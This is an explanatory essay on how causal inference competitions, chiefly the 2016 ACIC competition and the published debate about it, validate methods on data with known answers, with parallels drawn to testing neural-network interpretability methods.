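# What causal inference competitions teach about validating interpretability methods

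## Why both fields test methods on cases with known answers

Causal inference is the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure or how much a training course raises wages. Interpretability researchers study neural networks, the trained programs behind modern AI, and try to identify what in a network or its input produces its behaviour. In both fields, the correct answer to a real problem is usually unknown, so researchers can't use it to check a new method. They therefore build test cases whose correct answer, the *ground truth*, they know because they built it in or measured it independently. Causal inference researchers have held public competitions on such cases since 2016, and statisticians still argue about what the results mean.

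### The missing outcome

The table below gives invented exam marks for four pupils who could take a tutoring course. $Y(0)$ is the mark a pupil would get without the course, and $Y(1)$ is the mark the same pupil would get with it. These are the pupil's *potential outcomes*, and the difference $Y(1)-Y(0)$ is the effect of the course on that pupil. The table can list both marks for every pupil only because they are invented.

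| Pupil | Earlier marks | $Y(0)$ | $Y(1)$ | Effect | Took the course | Mark on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | low | 50 | 60 | 10 | yes | 60 |
| Ben | low | 50 | 56 | 6 | yes | 56 |
| Carla | low | 50 | 58 | 8 | no | 50 |
| Dev | high | 80 | 84 | 4 | no | 80 |

A real school would have only the earlier marks and the last two columns. It would know that Ana got 60 but could never find out that she would otherwise have got 50. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name they trace to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). More data of the same kind does not help, because each new pupil is also missing one of the two marks.

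Comparing tutored with untutored pupils does not solve the problem. The course raises every pupil's score, by seven marks on average, but the comparison makes it appear to lower scores by seven. Ana and Ben, who took the course, average 58, while Carla and Dev, who did not, average 65. This gap arises because the weaker pupils took the course, and they would have scored even lower without it.

A researcher must first choose the *estimand*, the exact quantity to estimate. The *average treatment effect* over all four pupils is 7. The *sample average treatment effect on the treated* (SATT) is the mean effect among those who took the course. Ana and Ben took it, and their mean effect is 8. The *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE) is the mean effect among people with given characteristics. It is 8 for pupils with low earlier marks and 4 for those with high ones.

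The school can recover the sample average treatment effect on the treated (SATT) by comparing pupils with similar earlier marks. Among pupils with low earlier marks, those who were tutored average 58, and Carla, who was not tutored, has 50, so the SATT is 8. This comparison works under two conditions.

*Ignorability* means that, once the measured variables $X$ are accounted for, who received the treatment, marked by $Z$, is unrelated to the potential outcomes, or $Y(0),Y(1)\perp Z\mid X$. The table satisfies this on average because, among the pupils with low marks, both the tutored and the untutored would average 50 without the course and 58 with it. Suppose instead that Carla had an unrecorded illness all term and her mark without the course was 40. The same calculation would give 18 instead of 8, and nobody could detect the mistake from the school's records.

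*Overlap* means that people with the same measured characteristics could have been either treated or untreated, or $0<\Pr(Z=1\mid X)<1$. Dev violates overlap because no pupil with high marks took the course. The records therefore contain nothing about what it does for pupils like him, and the overall average of 7 can't be estimated from them. The SATT still can, since it needs untreated counterparts only for the treated. For the 2016 competition, described in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) chose the SATT as the estimand, made ignorability hold by construction and guaranteed overlap only for the treated. In some of their datasets, they barred people with extreme values on several variables from treatment, which left untreated people who resembled nobody in the treated group.

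Comparing like with like is easy with one two-valued variable, but with dozens of variables almost every person is unique. Methods differ in how they find or construct a fair comparison. Some match each treated person to similar untreated people, some reweight the untreated group, and others model the outcome directly to predict the missing value. Researchers test these methods because they can give different answers on the same data.

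### Scoring an estimate

Suppose a method runs on $n$ test datasets, the true effect in dataset $i$ is $\theta_i$, and the method returns $\hat\theta_i$. *Bias* is the average error, and *root mean squared error* (RMSE) is the typical size of the error whatever its direction:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i),\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2}.$$

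Suppose the true SATT is 8 in each of four datasets. Method A returns 4, 12, 4 and 12, while method B returns 9 every time. A has zero bias and an RMSE of 4. B has a bias of 1 and an RMSE of 1, and most users would prefer B.

The choice between two such methods can depend on the size of the test datasets. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) give a hypothetical example in which the biased but precise method has the lower RMSE below 60 observations and the unbiased method has the lower RMSE above that. A tester who uses only one sample size may therefore unintentionally determine which method scores better.

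*Coverage* is the share of test cases in which a method's stated uncertainty interval contains the true value. If A and B both report their estimate plus or minus 3, A's coverage is zero and B's is 100 per cent. A method's 95 per cent intervals should have coverage near 95 per cent. A method can reach that level just by making its intervals very wide, so Dorie and colleagues also reported interval length.

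The last score concerns individuals. *Precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects* (PEHE) is, despite its name, an error: the RMSE of the individual-level effect estimates within a dataset. Imagine a method that looks at the four pupils and assigns an effect of 8 to each. Its errors are −2, 2, 0 and 4, so

$$\text{PEHE}=\sqrt{\frac{4+4+0+16}{4}}=\sqrt6\approx2.4.$$

Its estimate of the SATT is exactly right. A school could use that estimate to decide whether the course was worth running for the students who took it, but not to decide whom to tutor next year.

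Scores from a finite number of simulated datasets also have sampling error, which researchers often overlook. Morris and colleagues reviewed a sample of 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, and 93 did not mention it.

Bias, RMSE, coverage and PEHE all require the true effect. We can test a method that predicts exam marks by hiding some recorded marks and comparing them with its predictions, but causal effects are never recorded, so there are none to hide. *Synth-Validation* (2017) concludes that there is no way around simulating data with known effects. This is true for individual effects, but randomised experiments can supply an average effect.

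### What interpretability methods return

Suppose a network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and has just classified one as favourable. An *interpretability method* is a procedure for identifying what in the network or its input produced that classification. Methods differ in the kind of output they give.

- A *feature attribution* is a score for each part of the input, here each word, meant to show how much it contributed to the output.
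- A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections claimed to carry out a particular task, here telling praise from complaint.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Someone then labels each feature by looking at the texts that switch it on.
- Verbal tools return sentences. The model in *Activation Oracles* (2025) takes in another model's *activations*, the numbers that make up its internal activity, and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

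A *natural language autoencoder* can score well even when its descriptions contain false claims. In the method described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), one model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports reconstruction scores of about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, for three of Anthropic's Claude models, but objects that the score compares vectors and does not measure whether the description is true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that does not fall with training.

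### Why nobody has the answer key for a real network

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. There is no design document to check a proposed circuit against.

Judging a method by whether its results look plausible is a poor substitute for testing it on known answers. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis without the proper statistical correction found regions that appeared to respond to emotional scenes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Attributions, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier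 reading the activations of a randomised language model could tell positive from negative film reviews with some success. The activations still carried information about the words, and the classifier learned to predict sentiment from it.

Large networks pose a further difficulty with no close match in the tutoring example. They often contain redundant pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, so two incompatible circuits can pass the same test. Researchers can rerun a network with one part altered, which nobody can do with a pupil's year, but the results may still fit several explanations equally well, a problem statisticians call *non-identifiability*.

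The SATT is one number, with a definite value even when nobody can observe it. An explanation of a network, by contrast, has to answer many questions at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that there is a definite best explanation only after the researcher has declared which questions count, what form the explanation may take and how to measure its errors. Even then, several explanations may tie for best. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all, since people can correctly describe the same computation at several levels of detail. Causal inference researchers settle much of this by naming an estimand, but interpretability researchers often haven't specified their target in this way. Building a test case with a known answer at least requires them to say what would count as right.

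### Three kinds of test

In a *fully synthetic* test, the tester invents everything. To test a causal method, the tester writes a *data-generating process* (DGP), the rule, usually with random parts, that produces the data. To test an interpretability method, the tester uses a small network whose internal mechanism they wrote or dictated. These tests are attractive because they give the tester control. A tester can make ignorability fail by a chosen amount, or push conditions to an unrealistic extreme to find where a method breaks.

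The drawback is that synthetic data contain only what their designers knew how to include. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) take this objection seriously in *Position*, though they defend synthetic experiments as essential. Simulations often draw little on real data. Of the 97 simulation studies in the Morris sample that drew data from a specified model, 69 used no data to choose the model's settings.

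*Semi-synthetic* tests keep some real variables and simulate the rest, usually the outcome. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) adds simulated relationships to the records of real intensive-care patients. The closest equivalent in interpretability is a *model organism*, a model trained to have a known behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing used versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. A judge model then had three attempts to identify the word from the autoencoder's description. In *Pando* (2026), the planted behaviour follows a known decision tree, and methods are scored by how much they improve predictions of what the model will do next. Because the tree specifies the behaviour but not the network's internal steps, this kind of test can check predictions but not whether a proposed circuit is correct.

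These tests may be less trustworthy than their real data makes them look, because the part under test is simulated. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) warns that researchers may unintentionally build the simulation on variables they know their own method will recover, and recommends competitions in which one group makes the data and others analyse it.

Another remedy is to fit the *generator*, the procedure that produces the test cases, to real data. *RealCause* (2020) does this until its output is statistically indistinguishable from the original. But the original data don't include the outcomes subjects would have had under the treatment they didn't receive, so a close match doesn't show that the generator has the right effect. When Poinsot and colleagues ran RealCause on 100 versions of a benchmark with known effects, the average effect it produced was off by 0.95 on average and by 9.45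 in the worst case. The true effect in the example they first replicated was 4.02.

The third kind uses *real cases with an independent check*. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so comparing the treated and untreated groups is fair apart from luck. A tester can replace the untreated group with people from an ordinary survey and see whether a causal method still recovers the experimental result. The tester can also drop participants selectively, which creates the kind of distortion seen in the tutoring table.

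The outcomes here are real, but Dorie and colleagues list reasons for caution about the survey version. Each such study represents only one data-generating process. If a method misses the benchmark, the tester cannot tell whether the method was bad or the ignorability assumption failed. The benchmark is also an estimate, so it is unclear how closely a method should match it. No experiment can be used to calculate PEHE (precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects), because it does not reveal anyone's outcome both with and without treatment.

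Bazzani and Mossing also have a test of this third kind. They gave the unmodified Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. Whenever the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square from that question and asked it again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced the model. A judge then had to determine whether it had, using only the autoencoder's description. The questions were staged, but nobody had trained the influence into the model, and the researchers checked for it by rerunning the model.

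Recovery of the secret word kept improving through most of the autoencoders' training, while detection of the hint's influence stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds. The tests also require different answers, a word in the first and a fact about what the model would otherwise have done in the second, so the gap does not prove that planted cases overstate how well a method works. But anyone who tracked only the first score would not have known that the second had stopped improving. The extent to which a score or rank on test cases predicts performance on real ones is called *transfer*, and neither field can assume it.

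## The 2016 competition and what it found

In April 2016 Dorie and four colleagues invited the 800 or so people on the mailing list of the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC) to compete at estimating causal effects. They presented preliminary results at the conference in May. Entrants had to estimate the mean effect among the people treated (the SATT) in datasets where the organisers knew its value. The organisers knew of no earlier competition of this kind. Previous causal competitions had asked entrants to identify which variables caused an outcome, not to estimate the size of a given cause's effect.

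### Why the organisers wanted a competition

The organisers were unhappy that the person who tests a new statistical method is usually its inventor. Inventors typically compare their method with two or three rivals, often older ones. They know how to tune their own method and may run a rival without tuning it. Dorie and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by their co-author Jennifer Hill as an example. Inventors also choose the score, so they can report bias but not RMSE, or leave out coverage.

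The test data had problems too. Many simulations used only a few data-generating processes, with normally distributed variables, while real records mix counts, categories and skewed measurements. Other simulations copied one specialised application so closely that nobody could generalise from the results. Researchers also seldom publish inconclusive comparisons.

In the 2016 competition, one group built the datasets and other people supplied the methods. The organisers could not enter, though they ran a plain linear regression as a baseline. They had no public leaderboard and allowed no repeat submissions, because repeated scoring lets entrants tune a method to the test. Afterwards they published the code for the datasets and the scoring so anyone could try another method.

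Entrants could analyse 20 datasets by hand in the do-it-yourself track or, in the black-box track, submit a program that the organisers ran on 7,700 datasets. The published comparison covers 30 methods including the baseline, 15 in each track.

Dorie and colleagues note in their list of entrants that some people submitted a method as representative of their field, and that it may not match their own view of best practice. The organisers had assumed that entrants would want their methods to succeed and would implement them well, which was not always the case. One entrant supplied four standard commands from the statistics package Stata. Another entered ordinary linear regression, described as the state of the art in labour and development econometrics.

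Some of the builders and entrants also knew each other. Hill's 2011 paper had proposed estimating causal effects with BART, a tree-based method that became one of the winners. Nicole Carnegie, one of two people who separately entered BART, had written a paper with Hill and Dorie. None of this suggests that anyone tuned the test to BART, but people who have worked on a method for years have a sense of which data are hard and interesting, and they can build that sense into a data generator even if they don't enter the competition. The organisers hoped their mix of disciplines would keep the data from favouring one type of method.

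### How they made 7,700 datasets

The organisers used real records from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, which studied pregnant women and their children between 1959 and 1974 and has public files covering more than 55,000 pregnancies. They imagined a twin study of whether birth weight affects IQ, and picked *covariates*, the background variables that such a study might adjust for. After they dropped incomplete records, 4,802 remained, with 58 covariates. Real records preserve the natural relationships among variables, such as any link between family income and smoking.

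The competition took its covariates from the birth-weight study, but the organisers invented both the treatment and the outcome. *Atlantic Causal Inference Conference Competition 2016 Simulation*, Dorie's manual for the software that regenerates the data, lists covariates such as days of breastfeeding and head size at one year. An analyst in a real study of birth weight would hesitate to adjust for these, because they come after birth and birth weight may affect them. Adjusting for them does no harm in the competition, because the treatment and outcome are invented. The released columns also have no descriptive names, so knowledge of pregnancy or child development does not help.

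Inventing the treatment and the outcome let the organisers guarantee ignorability and control how hard each dataset was. For each dataset the generator drew two random functions. The *treatment function* gives each person's probability of treatment, and the *outcome function* gives their expected outcome with and without it. The generator then assigned treatments at random with those probabilities and added noise to the outcomes. Dorie and colleagues describe functions built by adding and multiplying small pieces. With two covariates, $a$ and $s$, one could look like this:

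$$g(a)+h(s)+p(a)\,q(s).$$

The generator picks each of $g$, $h$, $p$ and $q$ at random, and each may be a straight line, a curve or a jump at some threshold. Suppose $a$ is a mother's age and $s$ is her smoking, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1. An invented outcome function of this form, with a treatment effect added, might be

$$E[Y\mid a,s,Z]=(0.5a-0.8a^2)+0.4\,I(s>0)+0.3a\,I(s>0)+Z(0.6+0.2a),$$

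where $I(s>0)$ is 1 for heavier smokers and 0 for everyone else, and $Z$ is 1 for treated people. Among lighter smokers the untreated outcome rises with age and then falls. It jumps at the smoking threshold for a mother of middling age, and age matters differently on either side of that threshold. The treatment adds 0.6 for a mother of middling age and more for an older one. A linear regression with one slope for age, one for smoking and one treatment effect can't reproduce these shapes.

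The competition's functions could use many more covariates, and some included an exponential term. The generator rescaled outcomes to a standard deviation of about 1, and the organisers reported errors in units of the outcome's standard deviation.

They varied six properties.

| Property | Levels |
|---|---|
| Shape of the treatment function | Linear, polynomial, or with steps |
| Shape of the outcome function | Linear, with steps, or with an exponential term |
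| Share of people treated | Baseline of 35% or 65% |
| Overlap | Full, or with some people barred from treatment |
| Alignment | Each treatment term has about a 25% or 75% chance of also entering the outcome function (no alignment in two settings) |
| Variation in the effect | None, or an effect that depends on about three or about six outcome terms |

The call for entries also listed the size of the effect, but the organisers could not set it directly, so it varied with their other choices. The median SATT was 0.68 standard deviations, and half the datasets fell between 0.57 and 0.79.

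*Alignment* is the extent to which the same terms appear in the treatment function and the outcome function. A covariate, or a term built from it such as the square of age, can bias a comparison only if it affects both who gets treated and how they fare. Suppose equal numbers of mothers have age −1, 0 and 1, and the outcome is $a+a^2+Z$, so the true effect is 1 for everybody. An analyst runs a regression that adjusts for age but not its square.

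If the chance of treatment rises in a straight line with age, from 1/4 to 1/2 to 3/4, the regression still gives 1 in a large sample. The average of $a^2$ is 2/3 in both groups, so leaving it out does not bias the estimate. If instead the chance of treatment is 3/4 for the youngest and oldest mothers and 1/4 for those in the middle, the average of $a^2$ is 6/7 among the treated and 2/5 among the untreated. The regression then counts the effect of that gap as part of the treatment effect, which it estimates at about 1.46.

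High alignment therefore creates more potential for bias, but when alignment is low, a method has to find the few shared terms among many that affect only the treatment or only the outcome.

The six properties combine into 216 settings. The organisers discarded those they thought trivial or redundant, such as simple linear ones, and kept 77. For the black-box track, they generated 100 datasets in each setting, or 7,700 in total, all using the same 4,802 people. The 20 datasets for hand analysis came from 20 of the 77 settings. Dorie also describes a software flag for individual simulations the organisers would have rejected as "uninteresting".

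This selection affected which methods could win. Only 6 of the 77 settings listed by Dorie and colleagues have a linear outcome function. The other 71 have steps or an exponential term, so a method that could fit only straight lines was almost certain to do badly. The organisers wrote that they were more interested in cases where the simplest methods fail. They also never varied the number of people, so the results don't show whether a flexible method would keep its lead in a study of 200.

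### Who did well

Methods that fitted the outcome without fixing the shape of the function in advance did best. Four black-box entries, BART and three *ensembles*, stood out on both bias and RMSE. Ensembles fit several kinds of model, then choose or combine them according to how well each predicts data it was not fitted to.

*Bayesian additive regression trees* (BART) predicts the outcome by adding up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a few yes-or-no questions, and built-in limits on the trees help avoid fitting noise. BART includes the treatment as an input, so it estimates the effect on a person by predicting their outcome with and without the treatment and taking the difference.

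Most methods had a bias and an RMSE of at most about 0.05 standard deviations, or about 7 per cent of the median effect of 0.68. Average bias was negative for every method, because the effects were mostly positive and most methods pull their estimates towards zero.

Flexible modelling of the treatment helped less. Three entries that concentrated on it finished behind the leaders and behind BART, which did not model the treatment at all. The six black-box methods with the highest RMSE were the two linear regressions and the four Stata commands. This is good evidence that such methods fail with default settings when outcomes are curved. It is weaker evidence about what a committed expert could do with them, since nobody may have been trying to make them win. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rejoinder*, their reply to published comments, that some very popular methods also did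 poorly in the do-it-yourself track, where researchers could adapt them by hand.

On the 20 datasets in that track, the two most accurate of the 30 methods were hand analyses by John Lockwood of the Educational Testing Service. He modelled both treatment and outcome with *boosted trees*, each built to correct the errors of earlier ones, and reweighted the untreated people so that their averages matched those of the treated. The leading black-box programs came next. The organisers were reluctant to conclude much from 20 datasets, and the result doesn't settle whether experts beat automatic methods.

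Lockwood also entered a method whose description jokingly includes "unmentionable and unreplicable incantations". Even if a hand analysis scores well, other researchers may not be able to repeat the steps that produced the score.

The methods were much worse at quantifying uncertainty. BART's 95 per cent intervals contained the true SATT in about 82 per cent of datasets, and those of the Super Learner ensemble, entered with a correction described below, did so in about 83 per cent. Nine of the 24 black-box methods that the organisers eventually compared had coverage below 75 per cent. The intervals from h2o, another leading ensemble, averaged 6.1 standard deviations in length, about nine times the median effect. A user could learn almost nothing from intervals that wide, even though h2o's estimates were usually good.

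The competition provided little evidence about how well methods estimate effects on individuals, because only some methods returned these estimates. BART and calCause, an ensemble from IBM, had noticeably lower PEHE (the error in estimated individual effects) than the other two methods that returned them, but those two were simple methods based on linear models. BART took about 29 seconds per dataset, while calCause took nearly 28 minutes.

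### Changing the methods after seeing the scores

After the conference the organisers reopened the competition. The Super Learner team resubmitted their program with BART added to its set of models. The organisers built eight more methods by altering or combining leading entries, to find out which components mattered.

Several changes used the *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a person with given covariates receives the treatment. One version of BART took it as an extra input. Another added *targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (TMLE), which uses the propensity score to adjust an outcome model's estimate. The organisers also ran BART's random fitting procedure from several starting points and tried intervals that were symmetric around the estimate.

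| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Change in interval length |
|---|---|---|
| BART as entered | About 82% | |
| BART with several starts and symmetric intervals | About 90% | Slightly longer |
| BART with several starts and the propensity score as an input | Just over 90% | None |
| BART with TMLE | Close to 95% | About 50% longer |
| Super Learner with TMLE, as entered | About 83% | |
| Super Learner with TMLE and BART | About 92% | None noticeable |

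Not every alteration worked. One version of Super Learner was fitted to treated and untreated people together and did much worse than the original. The organisers thought this was probably because many of its component models could not represent an effect that varies from person to person.

The organisers had mostly tested the changes to BART one or two at a time. Carnegie (2019), in *Comment*, tried combining them on the same data. Bias was minimal with every version. Each change improved coverage, both alone and in combination, but TMLE helped least and made the intervals considerably wider.

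Dorie and colleagues report the effect of adding TMLE to a version of BART that already had several starts, the propensity score and symmetric intervals. Coverage rose only from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, while RMSE rose from 0.016 to 0.022 and average interval length from 0.04 to 0.07. The organisers accepted that TMLE was less helpful than they had first thought. It had looked like the best remedy when they added it to a version of BART without the other improvements.

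An RMSE of 0.016 is about 2 per cent of the median effect, but it is not comparable with the original entries' scores because the researchers chose these changes after seeing the results, then scored them on the same 7,700 datasets. The organisers were not surprised that the late versions did well. With so many datasets, lucky fits to particular ones probably explain little of the gain. The greater danger is that the changes work well only on data from this generator, with its 58 covariates, fixed sample size and particular set of curves and steps. Fresh datasets from the same generator would share these features, so only a test with a different generator could rule this out.

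The original entrants had to commit to their methods before seeing any scores, so their results are better evidence of how the methods would perform on new data, even where a late version scored higher. Now that the generator is public, Dorie and colleagues recommend the competition data as a convenient test bed for fine-tuning new methods, but researchers who use it that way lose the protection that the original rules provided.

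### Predicting which method will work on a new dataset

The method that performs best on average over 7,700 datasets may not be the one that best suits a researcher's own data. The organisers therefore tried to predict performance from 25 measures of each dataset's properties. A researcher could calculate some of these from real data, such as how well a linear regression predicts the outcome. Others, such as the correlation between the outcome and the true propensity score, require the answer key.

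Dorie and colleagues used these measures to predict the logarithm of the absolute error on each dataset for each of the 24 black-box methods, original and altered. They judged the predictions by *R-squared*, the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, from 0 to 1. With only the measures available to a researcher, R-squared rarely exceeded 0.10, and for BART it was 0.03. Adding the answer-key measures raised it to between 0.40 and 0.50 for just over a third of the methods, mostly weak ones, but only to 0.09 for BART.

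They then analysed all the methods together and divided the variation in log error by source.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences between methods | 0.914 | 37% |
| Average differences between settings | 0.130 | 5% |
| Methods doing better or worse in particular settings | 0.091 | 4% |
| Differences between datasets within a setting, unexplained | 1.308 | 54% |

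Known features of the methods accounted for 76 per cent of the differences between them, and the most important by far was a flexible outcome model. It lowered the log error by about 2, which makes the error roughly one-seventh as large if the logarithms are natural.

Much of the large unexplained share may be due to chance rather than to methods often failing for reasons nobody could identify. Suppose a method's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and every dataset is equally hard. Some estimates will still land very close to the truth by chance, and the logarithm exaggerates the difference between a small error and a tiny one. The variance of the log error is then $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23, whatever the bell curve's width. The unexplained variance in the competition was 1.31.

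The comparison is rough because the weaker methods' errors were not centred on zero, but it fits the finding that those errors were the most predictable. They had a systematic part that depended on the data, while the best methods' errors were mostly noise, which no measure of the dataset could predict.

The 4 per cent matters more than the 54 for choosing a method, because it means that the methods kept much the same order from one setting to the next. Inspecting a dataset first would seldom have changed the best choice. Inspection could still show how hard the problem was, since measures available to a researcher explained 81 per cent of the differences between settings. The hardest settings combined a curved outcome function with poor alignment, but these conditions were hard for methods in general, so recognising them did not help much in picking one. The organisers simply advised using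 a method with a flexible outcome model.

That advice depends on the datasets and methods in the competition. If the organisers had kept more of the simple linear settings or included small samples, plain regression might have matched BART in some of them, and the 4 per cent would have been larger. The 37 per cent would have been smaller if the competition had included only the leading methods. Ignorability also held in every dataset, but a researcher with real data cannot check whether it holds, and several critics raised this in published objections.

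Even for a researcher whose data resemble the competition's, the results offer only a sensible default method. The researcher cannot tell from the data whether their own estimate is close to the true value. The uncertainty interval is supposed to indicate how far off it might be, but for BART as entered in the competition, the interval missed the true value almost one time in five.

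## The dispute over whether its winners would succeed in practice

In February 2019 the journal *Statistical Science* published the organisers' account of the competition, six comments from other researchers, and the organisers' *Rejoinder*. Carnegie's comment was about improving BART, and the other five dealt mainly with how much a researcher with real data could learn from the scores. Even the sceptics accepted the scores. Zhao, Keele and Small (2019), in *Comment: Will Competition-Winning Methods for Causal Inference Also Succeed in Practice?*, wrote that they did not generally question the results.

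### Errors that the data cannot reveal

The organisers had guaranteed that an analyst could work out the effect from the recorded variables. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán objected in *Comment: Spherical Cows in a Vacuum* (2019) that real studies have no such guarantee, and that researchers need knowledge of the subject to judge whether they have the right variables.

His main example takes up the organisers' imaginary study of birth weight and IQ. Suppose low birth weight does nothing to IQ, but harmful events in the womb cause both low birth weight and low IQ. To put invented numbers on it, say that children average 90 if such an event occurred and 100 if it did not, whatever they weighed at birth. Say also that the event occurred in 60 per cent of low-birth-weight children and 10 per cent of the others. The difference between the two groups is then

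$$(0.6\times90+0.4\times100)-(0.1\times90+0.9\times100)=94-99=-5.$$

If the data include neither the event nor any proxy for it, every method in the competition will estimate an effect of about −5, even though the true effect is zero. A larger study would only narrow the interval around −5.

The same records could also come from a world with no harmful events, where low birth weight itself lowers IQ by five points on average and −5 would be correct. No analysis of the records can distinguish the two worlds, so a better analysis can't fix the mistake.

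It helps to split a method's error in two. Let $\theta$ be the true effect and $\hat\theta$ the method's estimate, and let $\theta^*$ be the answer that a perfect comparison of people with the same recorded characteristics would give with unlimited data. Then

$$\hat\theta-\theta=\underbrace{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(\theta^*-\theta)}_{\text{identification failure}}.$$

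In the example, $\theta=0$ and $\theta^*=-5$. The 2016 organisers guaranteed ignorability, and overlap for the treated, which made the second term zero, so the competition ranked methods on the first term alone. The blog post *Automated Predictive Evaluation of Causal Inference Competitions* describes causal inference as ignorability plus prediction, and every entrant as working on the prediction.

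Besides unrecorded causes, adjusting for the wrong variables can also make identification fail. If low birth weight slows a child's growth and slow growth lowers IQ, then head size at one year is part of the path from birth weight to IQ, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the analyst set out to measure. The mother's health before pregnancy might have the same correlations with birth weight and IQ, but the analyst should adjust for it. People can tell the two variables apart because they know which came before the birth. Hernán points out that the 2016 datasets contained no variables that analysts should have left out of the adjustment.

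The third source is how people come to be in the data. Hernán imagines a dataset that leaves out children with no IQ score, where both low birth weight and the mother's IQ affect the chance that the score is missing. Suppose again that birth weight has no effect on IQ, that children of higher-scoring mothers average 105 and children of lower-scoring mothers average 95, and that half the mothers at every birth weight are higher-scoring. If three-quarters of the low-birth-weight children with lower-scoring mothers miss the test and everyone else takes it, the low-birth-weight children who remain average 103 and the others 100. Low birth weight then seems to raise IQ by three points, and the analyst cannot correct this unless the records include the mother's IQ.

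Hernán did not blame the organisers for leaving these problems out. If they had hidden the harmful event, all the methods would have failed together and they would have learned little from the scores. But he concluded that a competition of this kind can guide practitioners only under ideal conditions. He compared anyone who seeks practical advice from one to the farmer in an old joke, who asks a university how to get more milk and hears from a theoretician that he has a solution, but only for a spherical cow in a vacuum.

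Dorie and colleagues agreed that expertise matters, but saw no reason why an expert could not choose the variables and then run one of the winning methods on them. That would address the problem with head size, but not the problem of an event that nobody recorded.

They disagreed that competitions must always guarantee ignorability. Entrants could submit a *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion, or bounds on the effect instead of a single estimate. In the birth-weight example, the false effect equals the event's effect on IQ multiplied by the difference in how common the event was, or $-10\times(0.6-0.1)=-5$. An entrant who reported an effect of −5 with a narrow interval would be wrong, but could correctly report that a hidden cause of this strength would explain the whole gap.

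This seems a fair answer to the claim that little could be learned, but the organisers would have to decide how strong to make the test's hidden causes, and an entrant who happened to assume a similar range would score well. Dorie and colleagues conceded that scoring would be harder. For failures of overlap, they suggested letting entrants choose an estimand that the data can support, with a penalty that weighs the gain in accuracy against the narrower scope of the question.

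Hernán also expected different winners if treatments changed over time. A doctor may change a dose each month based on a blood test that earlier doses have affected. The analysis then has to adjust for the test result, which is also part of the treatment's effect. Many of the 2016 methods cannot handle this, and Hernán thought methods designed for it would probably beat them. The organisers welcomed the idea of a competition on treatments that change over time and agreed that it would involve other methods.

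### How much a better analysis is worth

Zhao, Keele and Small claimed that, in practice, the bias from unrecorded causes is often larger than the bias from fitting a model of the wrong shape. Dorie and colleagues thought this was probably true. They added that most people in the field would agree, and that most research on methods assumes ignorability anyway, which they called an interesting cultural phenomenon. The assumption remains common. *So Many Choices* (Keele and Grieve, 2025), Keele's own guide with Grieve to choosing among methods that adjust for recorded variables, begins from the observation that non-randomised studies typically assume no unrecorded differences between the groups.

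The organisers defended the narrower focus by arguing that statisticians can reasonably take one problem at a time. Very popular methods had done badly in the competition, so even the smaller problem was not yet solved.

That is a good reason to keep studying estimation error. It is less help to somebody who has to choose a method this week. Suppose method A has a typical error (RMSE) of 0.2 IQ points when ignorability holds and method B has one of 2 points, with both centred on the truth. A is ten times as accurate. If an unrecorded cause now shifts both by five points, their errors become

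$$\sqrt{0.2^2+5^2}\approx5.00\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{2^2+5^2}\approx5.39.$$

B's error is now only about 8 per cent larger than A's. Whether the competition's ranking matters to a researcher depends on how much hidden bias there is, which the competition could not measure.

Zhao, Keele and Small therefore put more weight on *design*, the decisions about whom to compare and what to record, and on working closely with subject experts. Dorie and colleagues agreed in general, but pointed out that a well-designed study still needs a method to estimate the effect. They suggested that the competition represents the position of a researcher whose design has already removed hidden bias. For example, a school might allot places by lottery and give poorer families better odds. Because the odds depend only on recorded income, ignorability holds, but the analyst still has to adjust for income. The competition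 is good evidence about which methods to use for studies like this. Where everybody has the same odds, the choice of method should matter less, and the organisers found it hard to imagine a winning method doing any harm.

Good designs can also go wrong. Participants in randomised experiments drop out or don't take their assigned treatment. Researchers who have only existing records often plan the analysis as if they were running a randomised trial, an approach called *target trial emulation*. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* says this removes avoidable flaws from such studies, but warns that they remain prone to biases embedded in the records. Better design reduces identification failure, but researchers still can't confirm that they have eliminated it.

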